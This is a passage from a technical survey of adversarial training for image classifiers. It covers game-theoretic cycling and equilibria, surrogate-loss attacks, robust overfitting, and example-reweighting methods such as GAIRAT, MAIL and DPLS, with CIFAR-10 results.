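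PGD also finds only local maxima, so Mądry and colleagues consider a smaller region of the perturbation set in which the local maximum is the highest point. Danskin's theorem then applies to an attacker confined to that region, but the argument doesn't cover the rest of the set. If PGD finds a peak where the loss is 2 and misses one where it is 3, a training step could lower the first to 1.5 and raise the second to 3.5. The training loss would appear to improve even though the worst-case loss had risen.

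### A linear model in which the players chase each other

Adversarial training may not converge even if the adversary finds the exact worst change every time. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) studies a linear classifier with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x)), and an L2 penalty, ½λ‖w‖₂². Feature i has a mean of μᵢ for label +1 and −μᵢ for label −1, and the features are independent given the label. The adversary can shift each feature by up to ε. A feature is non-robust if |μᵢ| is at most ε, because the adversary can then push its mean to or past zero.

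They model adversarial training as alternating best responses. The adversary picks the change to the data that is worst for the latest classifier, and the learner then finds the best classifier for the changed data.

Suppose the first feature always equals y and the second always equals 0.1y, with ε = 0.2 and λ = 1. Ordinary training gives weights of about (0.99, 0.10). The adversary lowers both features of a positive example by 0.2, to (0.8, −0.1), and does the reverse to negative examples. With this penalty, the learner's best weights equal the altered features of a positive example, so they become (0.8, −0.1). The second weight is now negative, so the adversary raises a positive example's second feature to 0.3. The learner's weights become (0.8, 0.3), the next attack returns them to (0.8, −0.1), and training alternates between these two classifiers forever.

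Balcan and colleagues proved that the weight on a non-robust feature never keeps the same sign from one round to the next. The attack shifts the feature so far that it becomes predictive in the opposite direction, and the learner then relies on it again.

The game still has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by deviating. In the example, the adversary lowers the first feature by 0.2 but the second by only 0.1, which leaves the second at zero, where it carries no information. The learner's best weights are then (0.8, 0). The adversary can't gain by moving the second feature further because that feature has zero weight. Balcan and colleagues proved that an equilibrium always exists in their model, that every equilibrium has the same classifier, and that this classifier puts no weight on non-robust features.

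The cycle does little harm with a single non-robust feature, but 50 copies of that feature are enough to make the classifier fail under attack. The weights then alternate between vectors proportional to (0.8, −0.1, …, −0.1) and (0.8, 0.3, …, 0.3). Both classifiers get every unaltered example right. Under the worst attack, the first feature contributes 0.64 to y(w·x) and the others together contribute −1.5, so both get every example wrong. The equilibrium classifier still scores 0.64 under attack and gets every example right.

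Balcan and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulation with about 2,000 weak non-robust features and one robust feature that was right 70% of the time. Alternating training reached 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Minimising the exact worst-case loss, which has a formula for linear classifiers, gave 70% on both.

Adversarial training of neural networks usually takes only one gradient step per attack, which makes a large difference. In the two-feature example, steps of size 0.01 would lower the second weight by about 0.001 when it is positive and raise it by about 0.003 when it is negative, so it would end up jittering near zero instead of jumping between −0.1 and 0.3. In an experiment distinguishing MNIST zeros from ones, alternating training with one gradient step per attack produced a classifier about as robust as exact training did. Robust accuracy was 10 points lower with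 two steps and almost 20 points lower with three. The theorem is therefore a reason to avoid fitting each round of adversarial examples too closely, but only weak evidence that standard adversarial training cycles.

### Mixing attacks and mixing classifiers

The learner can also break the cycle by training on all the adversarial examples so far, which game theorists call fictitious play. In the two-feature example, the second feature would settle into about three shifts of −0.2 for every shift of +0.2. Their average is −0.1, the same as the equilibrium shift, so the learner's second weight tends to zero. The attacks keep changing while the classifier converges, much as AdaBoost's example weights can cycle while its combined vote settles. Fictitious play works here because the hinge loss is linear over the range of scores involved, which is not true of a deep network's loss.

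A defender can randomise too. Suppose an input has two permitted changes, and network A fails only on the first while network B fails only on the second. Each network alone has a robust accuracy of zero on this input. If the defender picks between the networks with equal probability after the attacker has chosen a change, the attack succeeds half the time. The expected error is linear in the defender's probabilities and in the attacker's, so the game again has the same form as AdaBoost's.

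According to Balcan and colleagues, Pinot and colleagues proved in 2020 that no Nash equilibrium exists when both the classifier and the adversary are deterministic. This is consistent with the equilibrium in the linear model, because Pinot's adversary attacks an input only if that would change the decision. Pal and Vidal found an equilibrium between the fast gradient sign method and randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to the input.

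Randomisation helps less against an attacker who can try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 99.9%. A mixture over networks also requires training every network in it.

Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*, replace the attack with a second network that outputs the changes to the inputs. They prove that the adversarial loss converges as the number of training examples grows. This statistical result doesn't establish whether training the two networks against each other finds the solution.

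### When the highest loss is not an error

In adversarial training, the learner minimizes a surrogate loss and the adversary maximizes the same loss. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that the surrogate suits only the learner. A surrogate such as cross-entropy is an upper bound on the 0-1 loss, up to a constant factor, so minimizing it is a sensible way to reduce errors, but maximizing it need not cause an error.

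Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can choose between two changes to the input. The first makes the network give the true class a probability of 0.11, one other class 0.09 and the remaining eight 0.10 each, so the answer is still correct and the cross-entropy is 2.21. The second makes it give the true class 0.49 and another class 0.51, so the answer is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first change and misses the one that causes an error.

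If the attack finds the true maximum, a low average worst-case loss still guarantees some robustness, although Robey and colleagues conclude that the surrogate removes all such guarantees. When a network misclassifies an input, it gives the true class a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy is at least 0.69. If the average worst-case loss were 0.1, at most 0.1/0.69 of the inputs, about 14%, could have an adversarial example. With ten classes, a loss above 2.30 also guarantees an error, because the true class then has less than a tenth of the probability. Maximizing the loss can therefore miss an adversarial example only when the maximum is between 0.69 and 2.30, and with two classes both thresholds are 0.69. But an average worst-case loss of 0.7 or more guarantees nothing, and networks that fail on half of their inputs can easily exceed that.

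In the non-zero-sum version, the learner still minimises cross-entropy, while the attacker maximises the score of a wrong class minus the score of the true class. The attack, BETA, runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the change that gives the largest difference. If the exact maximum is positive, the change that reaches it causes an error; otherwise, no change in the perturbation set can. BETA uses gradient steps on a non-concave function, so it can miss the maximum, as PGD can. It also needs nine searches per image on CIFAR-10.

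Robey and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with several methods. The table gives accuracies in per cent at the end of training and at the best checkpoint, which they chose on held-out validation data. Robust accuracy is the lowest accuracy under any of their five attacks, since no single attack was always the strongest.

| Training attack | Clean, best | Clean, last | Robust, best | Robust, last |
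|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 81.96 | 75.43 | 40.30 | 0.00 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71 | 83.21 | 43.64 | 39.45 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64 | 81.42 | 43.34 | 40.97 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37 | 85.30 | 44.32 | 44.12 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11 | 81.72 | 45.27 | 45.25 |

At the best checkpoint, BETA training with ten steps gains less than a percentage point of robust accuracy over PGD training. Its advantage is clear at the end of training, when the network is almost as robust as at its best checkpoint.

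When used to test nine finished networks from RobustBench, BETA came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack with 30 steps and no restarts. One of AutoAttack's components, a version of PGD that targets each wrong class in turn, came at least as close on all nine. Standard evaluation had therefore already dealt with most of the problem that Robey and colleagues describe.

Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, also give the attacker a separate loss. They reflect the surrogate loss about the origin, which turns an upper bound on the 0-1 loss into a lower bound. For the logistic loss and a score s = y·f(x), the reflected loss is −log(1 + exp(s)). At s = 10, the slope of the ordinary loss has a magnitude of about 0.00005 and that of the reflected loss almost 1, so an attack that depends on the size of the gradient no longer stalls on confident answers.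 With the reflected loss, they prove that PGD converges and bound the number of iterations needed to adversarially train a two-layer network of any width and initialization. The second result assumes that the data are linearly separable.

### Robust overfitting

Robust accuracy can keep rising on the training images while it falls on new ones. Rice, Wong and Kolter drew attention to this problem, called robust overfitting, in 2020. It was surprising because ordinary image classifiers can often train for a long time without much harm to their test accuracy.

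Robey and colleagues reproduced the decline in robust accuracy in the PGD run from the table. They attacked with 10 steps of PGD during training and 20 during testing, and cut the learning rate at epoch 100. Robust accuracy on the test images rose sharply right after the cut, then declined for the rest of training. Clean accuracy hardly changed between the best checkpoint and the last, so anyone who monitored only clean accuracy would have missed the decline.

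Early stopping, which keeps the best checkpoint on held-out data, avoids most of the damage. It also changes how methods compare. TRADES is 1.5 points more robust than PGD training at the end of training, but slightly less robust when the best checkpoints are compared. Differences in when each run stopped may also explain some of the nine-point gap between the TRADES and PGD networks on RobustBench.

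Robey and colleagues blame the surrogate loss for robust overfitting because their own method largely avoids such overfitting. Other evidence makes it unlikely that the surrogate is the only cause. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares perturbation limits of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and reports much milder overfitting at 2/255 than at the larger limits. Remedies that don't change the attacker's loss also help, such as data augmentation, small adversarial changes to the network's weights during training and, as Liu and colleagues found, an added allowance for finite-sample error. Other explanations involve noisy labels or the losses of individual examples, including hard ones.

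A shortage of data probably contributes as well. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites proofs that learning a robust classifier can take far more labelled examples than learning an accurate one, even in simple models of data. *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2023) showed that, with few examples, adversarial training can lower robust accuracy on new inputs for a natural class of perceptible changes, although it helps against the same changes when data are plentiful.

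### How the perturbation limit changes the margin

On separable data, ordinary gradient descent moves a linear classifier towards the largest l2 margin, regardless of which perturbations an attacker can use. Adversarial training replaces the score y(w·x) with the worst-case score, which is y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁ for l-infinity attacks of size ε. If the reasoning for ordinary training carries over, the direction of w should approach the unit vector (in l2 norm) that maximizes the smallest worst-case score over the training examples.

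In the earlier example, the input has one coordinate of 1 and a hundred coordinates of 0.1, and its negation has the opposite label. The best weights are proportional to each coordinate minus ε, or zero where that difference is negative. At ε = 0 the l-infinity margin is 0.18, as before. At ε = 0.05 the weights are proportional to 0.95 and 0.05, and the margin rises to 0.24. For 0.1 ≤ ε < 1, only the first coordinate has nonzero weight, and the margin is 1. The small coordinates lose all their weight once the adversary can erase them, as the non-robust features do in the equilibrium of Balcan and colleagues.

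### Why ordinary training can prefer a fragile network

In a two-layer ReLU network, the margin that training favours may be only weakly related to distances between inputs. Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, studied gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) on the logistic and exponential losses. They proved that once the network fits every training example, the direction of its parameters approaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions of a maximum-margin problem. The problem is to find the shortest parameter vector with y·f(x) ≥ 1 on every example. A point that satisfies these conditions need not be the optimum.

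*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves that every such solution can be fragile even when a robust network of the same kind exists. The proof assumes that the training inputs are nearly at right angles to each other, which limits the number of inputs to roughly the number of input dimensions. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes this limit by studying clusters of inputs whose centres are nearly at right angles, and measures robustness on new inputs.

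Suppose there are 10,000 input dimensions and 100 tight clusters, half with each label, whose centres have length 100 and are exactly at right angles to each other. A robust network can use one neuron per cluster, with a weight vector equal to the cluster's centre multiplied by 4/10,000 and a bias of -2. Each neuron outputs 2 at its own centre and is inactive at all the others. Its weight vector has length 0.04, so an input at a centre has to move by at least 50 before the network's output reaches zero.

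A linear classifier can instead use a weight vector that is the sum of all the centres, each multiplied by its label and divided by 10,000. It also classifies every cluster correctly, with a score of 1 or −1 at the centres, but its weight vector has length 0.1, so a move of 10 from a centre is enough to reach the boundary. The linear classifier responds to all 100 cluster directions, so an attacker can exploit them all at once, whereas the robust network responds to only one of them near any given centre.

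Frei and colleagues proved that the networks gradient flow approaches share this weakness, although they are not linear. With d dimensions and k clusters, a change of length at most a constant times √(d/k) flips the decision on almost every new input, provided that each label has a fixed share of the clusters. Apart from its sign, the same change works for all these inputs and for every network that gradient flow might approach. This is consistent with Szegedy and colleagues' observation that adversarial examples transfer between networks. The networks still classify new, unaltered inputs correctly, and making them wider doesn't make them more robust. A nearest-neighbour classifier would be robust on tight clusters, so the weakness comes from the training and not from the data.

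The theorems cover only two-layer networks, l2 perturbations and training without an adversary, and the vulnerability depends on having many clusters. Adversarial training would give the fragile network a high loss once the attack found the shared direction, but that alone does not prove that training would reach the robust network.

Ordinary training can favour robustness in other settings. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) cites a result by Min and Vidal that gradient flow finds robust networks on clustered data if the networks use a polynomial version of the ReLU. The paper's own theorem covers a ReLU network with two neurons and two training points, at −1 and +1. Gradient descent moves the decision boundary towards zero, its most robust position, from almost any starting point that already classifies both training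 points correctly.

The boundary approaches zero extremely slowly. Its position is a ratio whose numerator approaches a constant set by the starting weights, while the denominator grows only like the logarithm of the number of steps, t. The distance from zero shrinks like 1/ln t, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps. If the boundary is at 0.2 after a thousand steps, it reaches 0.1 after about a million and 0.05 after about a trillion. Increasing the step size as the loss falls improves the rate to 1/t for linear classifiers, but in a ReLU network a step that is too large can permanently deactivate a neuron.

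## Weighting examples within adversarial training

A trainer can combine the two methods by attacking every example as usual and then giving some of the attacked examples more weight in the loss. With x̃ᵢ for the attacked version of example i and wᵢ for its weight, the network's parameters θ minimise

average over i of [ wᵢ · L(θ, x̃ᵢ, yᵢ) ],

where the weights are nonnegative and average 1.

Weighting examples has little effect in the ordinary training of a large network, because the network ends up fitting every example, but attacked examples are much harder to fit. In *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found that networks which easily fit all the unaltered CIFAR-10 training images hardly reached zero error on the attacked versions within 100 epochs, and that far larger networks did only a little better. While errors remain, the weights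 can influence which examples the network gets right. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a network should use its limited capacity on the examples closest to the decision boundary, though later work argues for almost the opposite.

### Counting the attack steps an example survives

Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT), the method of Zhang and colleagues, measures how close an image is to the boundary by counting PGD steps. If κ is the number of steps for which the network still classifies the image correctly, out of a maximum of K, the weight before normalisation is

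w = ½ · [ 1 + tanh( λ + 5·(1 − 2κ/K) ) ].

With GAIRAT's common settings of K = 10 and λ = −1, an image the network misclassifies before the attack starts has a weight of almost 1. The weight is 0.5 if the image survives four steps, 0.12 if it survives five and 0.000006 if it survives all ten. Suppose that in a batch of 100 images, ten fail at once, ten survive four steps and 80 survive the whole attack. The first ten have two thirds of the total weight, the next ten have one third, and the 80 robust images together have about 0.003%. GAIRAT weights all images equally at first (for 30 of 100 epochs in one experiment) because the step count means little before the network has learned a reasonable boundary.

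AdaBoost and the focal loss measure difficulty by the size of the score or the loss. Zhang and colleagues argue that this works less well under attack, because a network trained on loss-maximising examples learns to prevent large losses, so the loss no longer separates important examples from unimportant ones. They also expected the weights to reduce robust overfitting by keeping the many images that already withstand the attack from outweighing the few that don't.

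On CIFAR-10, GAIRAT raised the robust accuracy of a 32-layer wide residual network (WRN-32-10) under 20-step PGD from 51.96% to 57.81% at the best checkpoint and from 46.73% to 53.76% at the end of training. Clean accuracy fell by only about one point. Under a stronger version of PGD, with 40 steps from each of five random starts, the gain was about four points at both checkpoints. However, Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that GAIRAT does not defend equally well against all existing attacks.

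### How the weights can mislead an attack

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) changed PGD only by multiplying the network's class scores by 10 before computing the loss that guides the attack. This doesn't change the network's decisions, because the highest score stays the highest. GAIRAT's robust accuracy at the end of training fell from 53.76% to 43.89% under 20-step PGD, and from 50.32% to 43.27% under the stronger version of PGD. Standard adversarial training, which GAIRAT was meant to improve, was more robust by this test. Its robust accuracy was 46.73% and 46.08% under the unscaled attacks, and scaling the scores only made those attacks weaker.

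Uneven weights can shrink the gaps between a network's scores. Suppose a network with two classes gets 90% of the attacked examples right. The correct class outscores the other by s on each of those examples and trails it by s on each of the rest. The average logistic loss is lowest when s = ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If reweighting raises the mistakes' share of the total weight from 10% to 40%, the best s falls to ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The network can therefore lower its weighted loss by shrinking its scores, without moving its decision boundary.

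Small gaps between scores affect an attack because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss lowers the true class's score and raises the other scores in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose the true class has a score of 1.0, the closest competing class 0.8 and each of eight other classes 0. The closest competing class then has only 22% of the probability that belongs to wrong classes, so the attack mostly raises scores that are far from the top. If all the scores are multiplied by 10, that class has more than 99% of the wrong-class probability, and the attack concentrates on the one class that could overtake the true one. The unscaled case resembles the problem Robey and colleagues found with maximising cross-entropy.

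If the gaps are already wide, multiplying them by 10 can do the reverse, because the true class's probability may then be so close to 1 that the gradient rounds to zero. This would explain why scaling weakened the attack on standard adversarial training.

Even 200 very small steps of ordinary PGD hardly lowered GAIRAT's accuracy, so the usual check of running an attack for longer would not have revealed the weakness. A version of GAIRAT trained with additional unlabelled images reached 59% accuracy under AutoAttack, but RobustBench lists 59.53% for an earlier method that used extra unlabelled images without GAIRAT's weighting.

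### Continuous weights, and a special rule for mistakes

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, attribute GAIRAT's weakness partly to its use of the step count, which takes only a few values and depends on the path the attack follows. For one image, 50 steps of ordinary PGD failed to fool the network, but a variant with momentum and an adjustable step size succeeded after about 15. GAIRAT would treat such an image as safe and give it almost no weight.

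Their method, margin-aware instance reweighting learning (MAIL), uses the network's probabilities instead. The probabilistic margin (PM) of an image is the probability of its true class minus that of the most probable wrong class. It is negative if the network misclassifies the image. The weight before normalisation is

w = 1 / ( 1 + exp( γ·(PM − β) ) ),

where β sets the point at which the weight is one half and γ sets how sharply it falls. Wang and colleagues tried the margin on both the clean and the attacked image, and the attacked one worked slightly better.

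MAIL-AT combines these weights with standard adversarial training, and MAIL-TRADES combines them with TRADES, using very different settings. In MAIL-AT, with γ = 10 and β = −0.5, an image with a margin of −0.8 has a weight of 0.95 and one with a margin of 0.5 has a weight of 0.00005. In MAIL-TRADES, with γ = 2 and β = 0, the same images have weights of 0.83 and 0.27. MAIL-TRADES applies its weights only to the stability term. The ordinary loss on clean images weights them all equally, so it still trains the network to separate its scores on easy images.

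Misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART), from 2020, treats examples differently according to how the network classifies the unaltered image. It multiplies the stability penalty from TRADES by 1 − p, where p is the probability of the true class on the unaltered image. The penalty therefore applies mainly to images that the network already gets wrong or nearly wrong. MART leaves the loss on the attacked image unweighted but adds a term that penalises the most probable wrong class, so any gain over standard training comes from several changes at once.

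Wang and colleagues tested all these methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs, for an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18) and for WRN-32-10.

| Training | ResNet-18, PGD with 100 steps | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WRN-32-10, PGD with 100 steps | WRN-32-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 48.91 | 44.90 | 49.43 | 48.46 |
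| GAIRAT | 54.81 | 33.35 | 58.74 | 40.30 |
| MAIL-AT | 55.25 | 44.22 | 58.86 | 47.10 |
| MART | 53.50 | 48.40 | 55.61 | 51.40 |
| TRADES | 52.66 | 48.10 | 54.88 | 53.40 |
| MAIL-TRADES | 53.68 | 50.60 | 57.40 | 53.90 |

GAIRAT gains six to nine points over standard adversarial training under PGD but loses eight to twelve under AutoAttack. MAIL-AT gains as much under PGD but falls about a point below standard adversarial training under AutoAttack. MART still gains about three points under AutoAttack. MAIL-TRADES beats TRADES by 2.5 points on the small network but by only 0.5 on the large one, which is close to the variation between runs. It also loses more than two points of clean accuracy on both networks. Adding MAIL's weights to MART lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 48.40% to 47.20%.

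Changing only the weights in an objective can raise or lower robust accuracy. On ResNet-18, TRADES scored 48.10% under AutoAttack without weights, 44.40% with GAIRAT's step-count weights and 50.60% with MAIL's weights. This fits the explanation based on score gaps, since GAIRAT's weights are far more uneven than those in MAIL-TRADES.

### Evidence that hard examples cause the overfitting

In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that training on the images an attack fools first does great harm. They measure an example's difficulty by averaging its loss under attack over all training epochs and ranking that average against the rest of the data set. The easiest CIFAR-10 images are typical views of their class, while the hardest are unusual, and some are ambiguous or mislabeled.

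Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on the 10,000 easiest, 10,000 random or 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images, with equal numbers from each class. Robust accuracy on the test set declined late in PGD training with the random images, but not with the easiest ones. The network trained on the hardest images performed close to chance on the test set throughout, and training for 600 epochs or changing the optimiser didn't fix this. Training without attacks on the hardest images still produced a usable classifier.

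The same pattern appeared when Liu and colleagues trained on the full data set and tracked groups of images by difficulty. The loss on the easiest tenth fell first. The loss on the hardest groups fell mainly late in training, when robust error on the test images also rose.

Their theory starts with a linear classifier under l2 attacks. An attack of size ε moves every example exactly ε closer to the boundary, so it doesn't change which examples are closest. Adversarial training therefore approaches the same maximum-margin separator as ordinary training, provided the data remain separable under attack. The examples with the smallest margins and the highest losses determine this separator.

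Liu and colleagues then assume that the data come from several components with equal noise. The two classes are further apart in some components than in others, and training uses examples from only one component. When the classes in that component are close together, the noise is large compared with the difference between them, so the learned direction is less accurate. The error rate under attack is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds rc − ε, where r is the test component's average distance from the ideal boundary and c is the cosine of the angle between the learned and the correct direction.

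For instance, suppose r = 2, and training on hard examples gives c = 0.6 while training on easy ones gives c = 0.9. Without an attack, the error rates are 11.5% and 3.6%. With ε = 1 they are 42.1% and 21.2%, so the gap grows from 8 to 21 points. By the formula, the gap stops widening once about half of the attacked test inputs are misclassified, although Liu and colleagues state that a larger ε always widens it.

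For nonlinear networks, Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Once the network fits the attacked training examples well, this bound rises with ε and with label uncertainty, the theorem's measure of difficulty. A high Lipschitz constant allows small input margins but doesn't prove that they exist. Exact constants are infeasible to compute for such networks, so they estimated upper bounds. At ε = 8/255, these were about 145,000 after training on the easiest images and 5.7 million after training on the hardest.

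The theorem and the experiments suggest that uncertain or wrong labels cause some of the damage. GAIRAT gives an image with a doubtful label the same high weight as an image that would help place the boundary correctly.

### Why an attack makes hard examples harder still

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, reach a similar conclusion using a different measure of difficulty. They mostly count how often the network misclassifies an image during training, but they use the size of the loss gradient to argue that an attack makes hard examples disproportionately harder.

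With the logistic loss, the gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct label. Without an attack, 1 − p is 0.38 for a hard example with a score of 0.5 and 0.02 for an easy one with a score of 4. An attack that lowers both scores by 1 raises these values to 0.62 and 0.05, so the gap grows from 0.36 to 0.57. Lee and colleagues prove that the gap between the gradients grows if the attack lowers the scores by less than their average, which is 2.25 here. In this example, the gap in 1 − p is widest at that point, because a stronger attack starts to make the easy example hard as well.

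They also model what happens when a network fits hard examples. Normal examples contain one robust feature, which predicts the label even under attack, and many weak features that an attack can reverse. Hard examples lack the robust feature and instead have a "memorisation feature", which looks robust during training but becomes weak on new data. Adversarial training on m normal and n hard examples weights the robust feature and the memorisation feature in the ratio m to n.

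According to the paper's theorems, robust accuracy falls as n grows. For normal examples, the published formula does not include an attack on the memorisation feature, so accuracy falls only if the classifier has a nonzero bias. The argument is simpler if the attacker can shift that feature too. Suppose the robust feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker can shift each feature by 1. Robust accuracy on normal examples is 84% with no hard examples in training and 77% with one hard example for every four normal ones, because the classifier then puts weight on the memorisation feature, which the attacker can exploit. The model assumes that what a network learns from hard examples won't carry over to new ones, so the real evidence has to come from experiments.

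Lee and colleagues trained networks on subsets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Ordinary training reached a clean accuracy of about 78% with either the easiest or the hardest images. Adversarial training reached a robust accuracy of 39.56% with the easiest images and 8.68% with the hardest, which is below the 10% expected from guessing.

They also left the 5,000 hardest images out of adversarial training. The resulting network had a robust accuracy of about 0% on those images, whereas a network trained with them could reach 100%. Part of this difference comes from choosing images that networks tend to get wrong. In a more telling test, they replaced the labels of these images with random ones. Robust accuracy on the test set hardly changed, whereas random labels on the 5,000 easiest images lowered it. The correct labels of the hardest images apparently add almost nothing to robustness.

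Removing the 10,000 hardest images from the full training set raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the 10,000 easiest lowered robust accuracy to 49.71%. The benefit of removing hard images shrank at smaller perturbation limits and when more than about the hardest fifth of the data was removed. Liu and colleagues found that networks can still benefit from the harder images if training stops early, so deleting them can discard useful training data.

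### Learning less from hard examples

Liu and colleagues tried weighting each attacked image by the probability that the network assigns to its true class. An image with a probability of 0.6 counts twelve times as much as one with 0.05, which reverses GAIRAT's order. They also tried adaptive targets, which replace part of the label with a running average of the network's past predictions. If the network has consistently predicted "cat" for an image labelled "dog", the target moves towards "cat", and the network no longer has to memorise the label.

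Lee and colleagues soften each image's label according to its difficulty. In ordinary label smoothing, the target probability of the true class might be 0.9 for every image, with the remaining 0.1 shared among the other classes. Difficulty-proportional label smoothing (DPLS) keeps a target of 1 for the easiest image and lowers it steadily to a chosen minimum for the hardest. With a minimum of 0.7, an image halfway up the difficulty scale has a target of 0.85. DPLS measures difficulty over the first 90 epochs, then smooths the labels.

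The next table shows robust accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255. Liu and colleagues used a 34-layer wide residual network (WRN-34) and AutoAttack. Lee and colleagues used a 28-layer one (WRN-28-10) and Adaptive Auto Attack (A³), a faster attack with adaptive starting points.

| Starting point | Network and attack | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast adversarial training | WRN-34, AutoAttack | Lower weights for hard examples | 44.48 | 46.15 |
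| Fast adversarial training | WRN-34, AutoAttack | Adaptive targets | 44.48 | 51.17 |
| Five epochs of fine-tuning with extra data | WRN-34, AutoAttack | Lower weights for hard examples | 55.49 | 56.41 |
| PGD training | WRN-28-10, A³ | Removing the hardest 10% | 51.80 | 52.56 |
| PGD training | WRN-28-10, A³ | DPLS | 51.80 | 54.03 |
| TRADES | WRN-28-10, A³ | DPLS | 54.08 | 55.19 |

The gains are mostly one or two points, but they hold under strong attacks. The one larger gain, nearly seven points from adaptive targets, was measured against a fast method that reuses each image's perturbation from one epoch to the next. Lower weights alone had little effect in some cases. For example, after one epoch of fine-tuning on SVHN, a data set of house numbers, they raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.02 points.

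Uniform label smoothing with the same average amount of smoothing as DPLS raised the PGD-trained network's accuracy under A³ by only 0.2 points, so the advantage of DPLS comes from concentrating the smoothing on hard images. DPLS also barely lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, whereas removing the hard images lowered it more.

Softer labels can also make a model look more robust under PGD than it is. On SVHN, adding DPLS to PGD training raised accuracy from 52.88% to 76.53% under PGD, but only from 35.20% to 42.01% under A³, a stronger attack. Weak attacks can therefore exaggerate the benefit of learning either more or less from hard examples. The results that favour learning less are more convincing mainly because the tests were stronger.

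### Later attempts to give hard examples more weight

Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training*, keep the idea of emphasising vulnerable images but change how to identify them. Their weight is

w = α · exp(−γp) · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x̃) ) + β,

where p is the probability of the true class on the clean image x, and the KL divergence is the one from TRADES. The constants α and γ control the strength of the weighting, and β sets a minimum weight for every image.

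With α = γ = 1 and β = 0.1, an image with p = 0.5 and a divergence of 0.5 has a weight of 0.40. A safe image with p = 0.95 and a divergence of 0.02 has a weight of 0.11, so it counts for about a quarter as much. Under GAIRAT, the ratio between the two weights could exceed 100,000 to one. The rule also handles some wrong labels better than GAIRAT does. If the network confidently classifies an image labelled "dog" as a cat before and after the attack, p is low but the divergence is small, so the weight stays near the minimum, whereas GAIRAT would give the image its highest weight.

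Fakorede and colleagues report consistent improvements over GAIRAT and MAIL under a range of attacks, including AutoAttack. However, GAIRAT and MAIL-AT are weak baselines under AutoAttack, since both scored below standard adversarial training in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

In 2023, Sow and colleagues proposed doubly robust reweighting, which derives the weights from DRO with a KL penalty, so each example's weight grows exponentially with its loss under attack. If the penalty coefficient is 1, an example with a loss of 3 has about twelve times the weight of one with a loss of 0.5. For two classes and a fixed set of attacked examples, Hu and colleagues' theorem suggests that this amounts to training with a steeper loss, which also gives mislabeled examples more influence.

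### A different perturbation size for each example

A trainer can also adjust how strongly to attack each image. Setting an image's weight to zero removes it from training, whereas setting its perturbation limit to zero keeps it as an ordinary training example, which can still improve clean accuracy.

Instance-wise adversarial training (Balaji and colleagues, 2019) adapts the perturbation limit for each image during training. Liu and colleagues compared these limits with their own measure of difficulty and found a correlation of 0.88, with smaller limits for harder images. They think this is why the method reduces robust overfitting. Max-margin adversarial training also sets a separate limit for each image, based on its distance from the current decision boundary.

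Friendly adversarial training (FAT) uses the same perturbation limit for all images but stops the attack soon after it fools the network. The attack therefore changes images near the decision boundary only slightly but runs in full on images far from it. In tests by Wang and colleagues, FAT raised ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 84.86% to 87.97% and lowered its AutoAttack accuracy from 44.90% to 43.90%. On WRN-32-10, clean accuracy rose by 1.9 points and AutoAttack accuracy fell by 1 point.

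### Raising the weakest class

Average robust accuracy can hide large differences between classes. Fakorede and colleagues cite CIFAR-10 measurements by Han Xu and colleagues in which an ordinary network classified about 89% of cats and 96% of ships correctly. After adversarial training, robust accuracy under PGD was about 17% for cats and 59% for ships, a gap of 42 points compared with seven for the ordinary network. Cats resemble dogs, so a small change to a cat image is often enough to move it across the decision boundary.

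Weighting by class is similar to group DRO with classes as the groups, and gives more weight to the classes with the highest robust error. Fair robust learning, proposed by Han Xu and colleagues, raises the weight of a class whose error exceeds the average by more than a set tolerance. It can also train that class with a larger perturbation limit, whereas instance-wise adversarial training uses a smaller limit for hard images. All the images in a class share the same weight, so a mislabelled image gains no more influence than a typical one in its class.

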